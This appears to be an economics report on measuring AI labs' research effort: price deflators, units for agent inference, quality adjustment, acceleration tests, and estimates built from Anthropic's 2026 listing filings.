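An input that starts at exactly zero is harder to handle, because its log growth is infinite and it may have had no earlier price to compare. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites a well-known precedent, Jerry Hausman's finding that the US consumer price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. The standard remedy is to assume an earlier price just high enough that nobody would have bought the product, and treat its arrival as a fall from that price.

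The constant-elasticity function from the previous section gives a size for this effect. If a new input takes a share S of spending once it is available, the same money buys more effort by a factor of

(1 − S)^(−1/(σ−1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above one. With a share of 10 percent, the gain is 11 percent if σ is 2 and 4 percent if σ is 4. The gain is larger when the old inputs are worse substitutes for the new one.

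It is debatable whether the gain belongs in research effort. The lab didn't use coding agents in earlier years because the agents couldn't do the work, not because chip-hours were too expensive. They can do it now because of research.

### Chip-hours, tokens, workdays and finished tasks

The choice of unit determines how much of that improvement enters the index.

Chip-hours, adjusted for the chip's speed, measure how much hardware time the lab gives up to run inference for research. They are also the natural unit for experiments, so an analyst can value inference and experiments at the same price.

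Tokens measure what the hardware produces, but some kinds cost far more than others. At Sol's prices, $600 buys 20 million tokens of output, 120 million tokens of new input or 1.2 billion tokens of input the system has already stored. Agents constantly reread their instructions and files, so a token count can grow quickly without much new work.

Agent-workdays measure how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, spread over agents running in parallel. An agent that takes all night to do a simple job adds more to this measure than one that does it in ten minutes. Faster chips can therefore reduce the number of agent-workdays even if the agents do the same amount of work.

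The last option is to count tasks finished to a fixed standard. This is closest to what a research manager cares about, but people also contribute to the finished tasks. OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Crediting each finished task entirely to the agent would count some human labour twice.

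A hypothetical lab quadruples its inference chip-hours in a year. Better software doubles the tokens from each chip-hour, and each agent produces tokens 1.6 times as fast. The new model needs a third as many tokens per task. The lab's other inputs and its algorithmic efficiency both triple.

| Unit for research inference | Growth | Return to research if inference's share is 10% | Return if its share is 30% |
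|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4-fold | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Agent-workdays | 5-fold | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Tokens | 8-fold | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Finished tasks | 24-fold | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The choice of unit changes the return by 0.13 when the share is 10 percent and by 0.29 when it is 30 percent. The second change is larger than those from most of the formula choices for steady trends.

### The falling price of a given performance

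To count work of constant quality, we need to know how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how the price of running each benchmark changed for models with the same score.

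| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Fall attributed to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | No estimate |

The last column uses only models with downloadable weights. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Gundlach and colleagues then remove a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware costs and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

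These results depend on which models the analysis includes and which score level it tracks. The table leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in hardware costs alone. On the same benchmark, prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

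Researchers at a frontier lab usually want the best model. The price of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. A lab can therefore pay more for each task it assigns, even while the price of matching last year's performance falls sharply.

The price of constant quality also varies with the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at a cost of $33.27. Three months later, Luna scored 83.3 percent at less than half the estimated cost. Luna also matched GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own test of debugging research systems, with 50.8 percent against 50.0. But on writing kernels, which are low-level chip programs, it scored only 22.4 percent against 29.3. A lab that used BrowseComp to convert Luna's work into GPT-5.5's would overstate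 how much kernel-writing it had bought.

Korinek and McKelvey apply such an adjustment to the whole US AI sector, covering both inference and research. They estimate compute from electricity use and the characteristics of installed chips, then value it at rental rates.

| Measure of US AI production | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Physical compute | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
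| Quality-adjusted output | 23.9-fold | 23.7-fold |

The inference price index starts with the cheapest model in each performance tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and chains the monthly price changes with a Fisher index. A new tier enters the month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't count as a price change. Token prices at constant performance fall 35-fold a year, but responses get 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer falls 16-fold. The adjustment for research and training uses an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year.

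Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 23.9-fold growth in 2024 is the simple average of 39-fold growth in quality-adjusted inference and 8.8-fold growth in quality-adjusted training. This is a Laspeyres calculation, so substitution bias inflates it. With equal spending shares, a Fisher or Törnqvist index gives 18.5-fold growth. They also have little evidence for the equal split between inference and research, assume stable profit margins, and warn that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. But none of these weaknesses would close the gap between 3-fold and 18-fold growth.

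### Should better models count as more effort?

A good reason to include quality in the index is that chip-hours don't capture improvements in a lab's AI agents. If a lab switches to coding agents that finish twice as many tasks on the same chips, more useful work goes into its research, but its chip-hours stay the same. If discoveries then speed up, an analyst using chip-hours will wrongly conclude that each unit of research effort has become more productive.

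The trouble is that the better agents are themselves a result of research. Tadepalli uses the 3.2-fold fall in Gundlach and colleagues' data, which is 1.17 in logs, as the main evidence for how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If a lab also used that fall to adjust its research inference for quality, the same discovery would appear on both sides of the division. When the adjustment grows as fast as algorithmic efficiency, the measured return becomes

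r ÷ (1 + rS)

where r is the return without the adjustment and S is inference's spending share. A return of 1 drops to 0.91 if the share is 10 percent and to 0.77 if it is 30 percent.

Korinek and McKelvey's figures show how large the effect can be. If algorithmic efficiency triples while physical compute grows 3.1-fold, the return to research is 0.97, leaving staff aside. If an analyst instead measures effort with the quality-adjusted training figure of 8.8-fold, which Korinek and McKelvey intended as a measure of output, the return is 0.50.

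Neither approach gives a useful measure of the return at a fully automated lab with a fixed stock of chips. Without a quality adjustment, measured effort never grows, so any progress implies an infinite return. If the adjustment equals the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the return is that growth divided by itself, which is 1 whether progress is speeding up or slowing towards zero. An analyst has to check instead whether the growth rate itself is rising.

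Cunningham and colleagues separate quantity from capability. They write the effective number of AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ

where K is research inference, C is capability and γ determines how much extra inference a gain in capability is worth. Their index of past effort uses only K. Capability enters later, in the part of the acceleration test that asks how much a better model raises research effort. An analyst can therefore change the estimate of γ without recalculating the lab's input growth.

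Leaving out C^γ is the better choice for a stable index because γ is so uncertain. For γ from 0.15 to 0.3, C^γ grows 8-fold to 67-fold a year at the frontier trend in capability. If inference has a 10 percent share and the rest of effort growth is threefold, including C^γ would lower a return of 1.00 to between 0.72 and 0.84.

But separating capability from effort causes a problem once agents do a substantial part of the work. Testing for a self-sustaining acceleration requires knowing how progress responds to *effective* effort, which includes capability. If the analyst leaves capability out of past effort, the measured return already includes some of the feedback from better models, so multiplying it by the strength of that feedback counts some of the feedback twice.

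Let G be the true value of the product in the test, which must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. With steady growth and constant training compute, leaving capability out inflates the return by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − G), so the test gives

G ÷ (1 − G)

This passes 1 when G is only 0.5, so the analyst would report a self-sustaining acceleration when the loop was half as strong as it needed to be. Growth in training compute inflates the result further, because it also raises capability. With a 10 percent inference share, a γ of 0.3 and a true return of 1, G is about 0.20 and the test gives 0.24, so the error is still small. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration largely avoids the error because it uses an efficiency estimate from 2024. An estimate based on data from 2026 onwards should add capability to effort when calculating the return, even if the published index of inputs leaves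 capability out.

An appendix to their paper distinguishes between better models and greater inference efficiency, which means getting more output from the same chips, for example by reusing stored calculations. The appendix multiplies K by this efficiency to get effective inference compute. Counting tokens instead of chip-hours would therefore count efficiency gains as research input even if the model never changed. AI already contributes to these gains, since OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with making several such improvements autonomously. In the appendix's model, this creates a second feedback loop, which can tip the system into self-sustaining acceleration when the loop through capability is too weak to do so alone.

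Tadepalli draws the line in a different place. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines effective compute as

X = ν × Z

where Z is the physical compute for running automated researchers and ν is how much task output each unit produces. The result is in researcher-equivalents. If a model gets better at a task it could already do, ν rises, so the improvement counts as efficiency. Capability means only the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

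Quantity can't always make up for quality. Under the formula K × C^γ, enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one at anything. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli's model allows such trade-offs within a task but not between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't.

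Tasks that only people can do limit how much a huge increase in effective compute can raise research capacity. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and effective compute initially equals the human research staff. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, a 100-fold increase in effective compute raises research capacity only 2.7-fold. The elasticity of capacity with respect to effective compute falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. An index that kept effective compute's initial weight of 50 percent would show a tenfold rise in capacity.

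Tadepalli's calibration measures research inputs by headcount, so it avoids counting better algorithms as both an input and an output. It also leaves out the chips that run AI agents, which mattered little when agents did little of the research. At OpenAI, total agent runtime overtook total human working time only in the summer of 2026.

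## Reported research budgets compared with deflated effort

No lab publishes a figure for its research effort, so outsiders have to start from the budgets companies disclose. The filings for Anthropic's stock market listing suggest that its research effort grew between 1.6-fold and 5.3-fold in a year. The range is wide mostly because outsiders don't know how Anthropic divides its chips between research and customers, or how much the price it pays for them has changed.

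### What the companies disclose

A US company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026. That bill covers chips for every purpose, including serving customers.

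Unconfirmed reports put Anthropic's research and development expense for the same half-year at $9.74 billion. The two figures add up to $18.7 billion, but the company's revenue and operating loss imply total operating expenses of only $17.0 billion, so the figures must overlap. A research expense that large would have to include research's share of the compute bill.

US accounting rules define research expense broadly, while the figures that analysts use for AI labs mostly cover compute alone:

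| Does the figure include... | Research expense under US rules | Anthropic: compute and infrastructure | OpenAI: research compute, 2024 | MiniMax: research compute | Z.ai: research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, paid in cash or shares | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Final training runs | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Only compute for making it | Only compute for making it | Only compute for making it | Only compute for making it |
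| Chips the lab owns | Depreciation, if used for research | Yes | Unclear | None; it rents | No |
| Compute for customers | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Epoch AI has split three companies' total spending into categories, using listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports for Anthropic. The staff costs include share-based pay.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
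|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |

These figures give an upper limit for the weight of researchers in an index. If every employee did research, and final runs used the shares of research compute estimated earlier (about 10 percent for Anthropic), pay would be 44 percent of research spending at Anthropic, 30 percent at MiniMax and 31 percent at Z.ai. The true shares are lower because some staff work in sales and administration.

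Growth rates are harder to get from the Chinese filings. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's research compute at $216 million for the year to June 2025. Subtracting the $183 million for the first half of 2025 leaves $33 million for the second half of 2024, so spending rose 5.5-fold between the two periods if both figures use the same definition. The same subtraction gives a negative number for MiniMax, because Denain and Wu's total for the twelve months to September 2025 is $141 million, while Epoch AI's total for the last nine of those months is $142 million. MiniMax presumably didn't stop its research in late 2024, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If the $142 million covers a full year, MiniMax's annual rate of spending was 25 percent lower than Epoch AI's table implies.

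OpenAI's accounts show $34 billion of total costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of that went to Microsoft. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so the price it charges may not be a market price. A supplier that owns shares in its customer can charge less for its chips if it expects to gain on the shares. If Microsoft did this, an index based on OpenAI's invoices would give compute too little weight. The discount would affect the measured growth of compute only if it changed over time.

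The results of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are even harder to interpret. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, and an earlier post by Parekh credits this to its AI business. Parekh describes SpaceX and Anthropic as increasingly two sides of the same compute bill, which suggests that SpaceX earns money by supplying compute as well as by developing models. The company-wide profit does not show how much xAI spends on research.

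Net losses are not a useful measure of research effort at any of these companies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which turn into shares and so became more expensive to honour as the company's valuation rose. Anthropic spent no cash on this part of the loss, and it funded no research.

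### Anthropic's compute bill

Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.808 billion in the same period of 2026. The second figure matches the sum of the half-year and third-quarter totals. Spending therefore grew 4.3-fold, a natural-log increase of 1.46.

The quantity of compute grew 6.1-fold if its unit price fell by 30 percent, roughly the long-run yearly decline, and 3.2-fold if the price rose by 35 percent, as H100 rents did in early 2026.

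Growth in the world's supply of chips is a rough check on these figures. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of new chips sold grew 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's share of the world's capacity would have risen by about a fifth if its compute grew 3.2-fold, and would have more than doubled if it grew 6.1-fold. Either is possible for a company whose revenue rose 13-fold, but the higher figure would require Anthropic to have taken a lot of capacity that would otherwise have gone to others.

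The nine-month totals also hide a steady acceleration. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Combining these ratios with the totals gives the quarterly figures:

| Quarter | Compute in 2025 | Compute in 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.94 billion | $3.39 billion | 3.6-fold |
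| Second | $1.39 billion | $5.56 billion | 4.0-fold |
| Third | $2.05 billion | $9.86 billion | 4.8-fold |

Some of the jump in the third quarter was a rise in price.

### Short-term compute in the third quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this to spending $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

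That was half of the quarter's compute bill. It was also more than the entire $4.3 billion increase since the second quarter, so Anthropic was probably already renting some chips at short notice. The company doesn't give the size of the premium. The table shows how much the size matters, assuming for simplicity that Anthropic rented nothing at short notice in the second quarter and that its multi-year prices stayed the same.

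| Premium for short-term compute | Rise in average price paid | Growth in chip-hours since the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.78-fold |
| 25% | 11% | 1.60-fold |
| 50% | 20% | 1.48-fold |
| 100% | 34% | 1.33-fold |

An ordinary price index would miss a shift toward more expensive contracts. If the index tracks the prices of short-term rentals and multi-year contracts separately, and neither price changes during the quarter, it will show no inflation, and all of the extra spending will count as extra compute. But a chip can run the same experiment under either contract. The deflator should therefore use the average price of comparable chip-hours across all contracts, which rises when a lab has to buy more of them at the higher rate.

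Bookkeeping determines whether the premium appears in the research budget. Anthropic uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, so it could reasonably charge the expensive hours to either. With a premium of 50 percent, research compute priced entirely at multi-year rates would look 17 percent cheaper than the same compute priced at the average rate. An analyst who deflates a research budget therefore needs to use the same prices the company used to prepare it.

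Donation matching and share-based pay can also change the apparent budget without changing the amount of research. The company recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with its shares. Counting that charge as pay would more than double the quarter's staff costs of $1.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating margin of 15 percent excluding share-based pay and these donations, which implies that the two totaled about $3.1 billion. Share-based pay was therefore roughly $1.1 billion, or about two thirds of staff costs if the $1.7 billion includes it.

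The form of a lab's compute contracts also affects its reported costs. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense as capacity became available, but is increasingly leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. It accounts for these leases more like investments in equipment. Suppose a lease costs $100 million at the end of each year for five years, with interest at 10 percent. The lab would record the equipment as a $379 million asset and depreciate it by $76 million a year, and the interest usually wouldn't count as an operating cost. A lab that switched from a $100 million-a-year cloud contract to this lease would therefore appear to cut its operating compute costs by 24 percent while using the same chips.

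### How much compute goes to research

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, which makes it risky to assume that research kept a constant share of the chips.

Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic come from reports of the company's own optimistic projections late that year, which included a gross margin of 40 percent, or 60 cents of serving costs per dollar of revenue. Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative, but their total fits the filing. They imply $6.8 billion of compute for 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, between the third quarter's $2.05 billion and the $3.39 billion of early 2026.

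At 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers took $1.53 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and left $2.85 billion for research and final training runs, or 65 percent of the compute bill. The same rate can't have applied in 2026. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so serving customers would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the whole compute bill. Serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, but Anthropic's total spending doesn't reveal by how much:

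| Cost of serving customers per dollar of revenue, 2026 | Left for research and final runs | Share of compute bill | Growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $5.5 billion | 29% | 1.9-fold |
| 30 cents | $8.8 billion | 47% | 3.1-fold |
| 20 cents | $12.2 billion | 65% | 4.3-fold |

Research spending on compute grew as fast as the total only if the cost of serving customers, relative to revenue, fell to a third of its earlier level. Better chips, more efficient software and higher-priced products could have caused that drop, but an analyst who applies the total's 4.3-fold growth to research is assuming that the full drop occurred.

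### Three estimates of effort

The calculation for Anthropic compares the first nine months of 2025 with the first nine months of 2026. It uses these steps:

1. **Research compute.** Subtract the cost of serving customers from the compute bill, using 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and 40, 30 or 20 cents in 2026. Then remove 10 percent for final training runs in both years, in line with the OpenAI estimate.
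2. **Research inference.** Assign it 1 percent of the remaining compute in 2025 and 10 percent in 2026. The rest is experimental compute.
3. **Researchers.** Working backwards from the third-quarter staff bill, with staff growing 2.8-fold a year, gives staff costs of about $4.0 billion for the nine months of 2026. Assume that half was for researchers, and that researchers cost $0.7 billion a year earlier.
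4. **Prices.** Assume that the price of compute rose by 35 percent, stayed the same or fell by 30 percent, and that pay for comparable researchers rose by 40 percent, 20 percent or not at all.
5. **Deflator.** Combine these price changes in a Törnqvist index and divide spending growth by it.

An unchanged compute price is a reasonable middle assumption. Rents fell during much of 2025 and then rose in 2026, so the average rents for the two periods differ less than the lows and highs do. Older fixed-price contracts and the lower cost per calculation on newer chips also offset some of the increase.

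| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2025 | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Research spending, 2026 | $7.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Growth in researchers | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Growth in experimental compute | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Growth in research inference | 14 | 31 | 61 |
| Deflator | 1.36 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| **Growth in effort** | **1.56** | **2.93** | **5.30** |
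| Growth in nominal spending | 2.13 | 3.04 | 3.96 |
| Growth deflated by consumer prices, up 3% | 2.07 | 2.96 | 3.84 |
| Return to research, if algorithmic efficiency tripled | 2.46 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

The middle case is close to the threefold growth in effort that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. This match doesn't strongly support their figure, because the low and high cases are both defensible and lead to opposite conclusions about the return to research.

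Deflating by consumer prices barely changes the nominal growth rate. This method looks accurate in the middle case, but only because the rise in researchers' pay and the flat price of compute happen to average 4 percent, close to ordinary inflation. It overstates the growth of effort by a third in the low case and understates it by more than a quarter in the high case.

Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which ones matter:

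| Assumption | Range | Growth in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving customers | 40 to 20 cents per dollar | 2.03 to 3.83 |
| Price of compute | +35% to −30% | 2.31 to 3.89 |
| Researchers' pay | +40% to no change | 2.84 to 3.04 |

Researchers' pay has little effect on the estimate because researchers account for only about a fifth of the spending. The split between experiments and research inference has no effect here because both use chip-hours at the same price. It would affect the estimate slightly if an analyst measured inference by how much work agents can do on the hardware. Li finds that the capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Treating that difference as an extra fall in the price of inference raises the middle estimate from 2.93 to 3.01.

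The unconfirmed figure of $9.74 billion for first-half research is consistent with the high case, or with research spending above it. If serving customers cost 20 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have had $5.7 billion of compute left for research and final runs in that half. Adding the entire staff bill of about $2.3 billion brings the total to $8.0 billion. The remaining $1.7 billion could be purchased data and other research costs, or serving customers could have cost less than 20 cents per dollar of revenue. If the $9.74 billion figure is correct, the low case is probably wrong about how compute was divided, although it could still be right about prices.

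### When the raw budget is the better guide

In logs, the error from using the raw budget equals the true change in input prices, while the error from deflating equals the mistake in the measured price change. The raw budget is therefore more accurate whenever the price data are off by more than prices actually moved.

This can easily happen at a lab with long contracts. Suppose the middle case is correct and Anthropic's compute price didn't change, but an analyst deflates with a rental index that rose by 35 percent. The analyst would estimate effort growth at 2.31, which is 21 percent too low. Using nominal spending growth of 3.04 as the estimate would be only 4 percent too high.

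Deflating is better when prices have clearly moved, even if the price data are imperfect. If Anthropic's compute price fell by 30 percent but the analyst's source showed a fall of 20 percent, deflated growth would be 10 percent too low, while nominal growth would be 22 percent too low.

A compromise for cases in between is to subtract only part of the measured price change. The best estimate subtracts half if prices are as likely to rise as to fall, and if measurement errors are unrelated to the true price changes and typically about as large. When rental indexes show prices moving in opposite directions, as they did for the B200 in spring 2026, this may be more sensible than relying entirely on one index.

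The raw budget is also the right number for questions about money, such as whether a lab can afford its plans. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 3.3 times its compute bill for the previous twelve. That figure helps in judging how much cash the company will need, but it isn't a forecast of effort, partly because payments can come before the chips do and partly because prices will change. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, in which case each dollar would buy more.

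### Disclosures that would narrow the range

The most useful additional data would be the share of compute used for research. If serving customers were known to cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, the range for effort would narrow from 1.56–5.30 to 2.24–4.04, even without better price data.

Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations enough access to its internal systems to monitor the figures. Its first snapshot can't show growth on its own, so the company would have to repeat the measurement with the same definitions. Averaging over a quarter would be better, because a single week can fall in the middle of a large training run.

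Strauss and O'Reilly propose a different set of disclosures for investors. The SEC already requires oil and gas companies to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of production, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to report the same for tokens, along with how much of their contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use. Multiplying token volume by the cost per token would give the cost of serving customers, and subtracting that from the compute bill would leave the cost of research and final training runs. Data on delivered capacity would also show whether a rising bill came from more chips or more expensive ones.

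They also point out that Anthropic hasn't yet filed its contracts with its cloud providers, even though SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which they substantially depend. These contracts could show actual prices, which would help with the other large unknown. But companies can often black out commercially sensitive terms, which would likely include prices.

A lab could publish its own deflator for research without revealing individual prices. Each year it would need to publish only the growth of its research spending and the growth of the matching price index. In the middle case these are 3.04 and 1.04, and anyone could divide the first by the second to get the growth of deflated effort. The lab's accountants have the invoices, chip-hours and pay scales, so they wouldn't need to choose among rental indexes. They would still have to follow common rules, such as valuing shares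 at the grant date, adjusting chip-hours for speed and leaving out final training runs.

This wouldn't give complete secrecy. If an outsider knew that pay had risen by 20 percent and made up a fifth of spending, they could infer from a deflator of 1.04 that the lab's compute price had hardly changed. That would interest the lab's suppliers and rivals. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce the problem.

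The lab could also have a reason to distort the index. A deflator that is too high makes research effort appear to grow more slowly, which would suit a company that had agreed to limit its pace. Independent evaluators could check the index against invoices, and the lab could publish two versions, one using the first period's purchases as the basket and the other using the last period's. If the lab buys the cheapest mix and its research methods haven't changed, the true growth of effort lies between the two results, which are 2.92 and 2.94 in the middle case.
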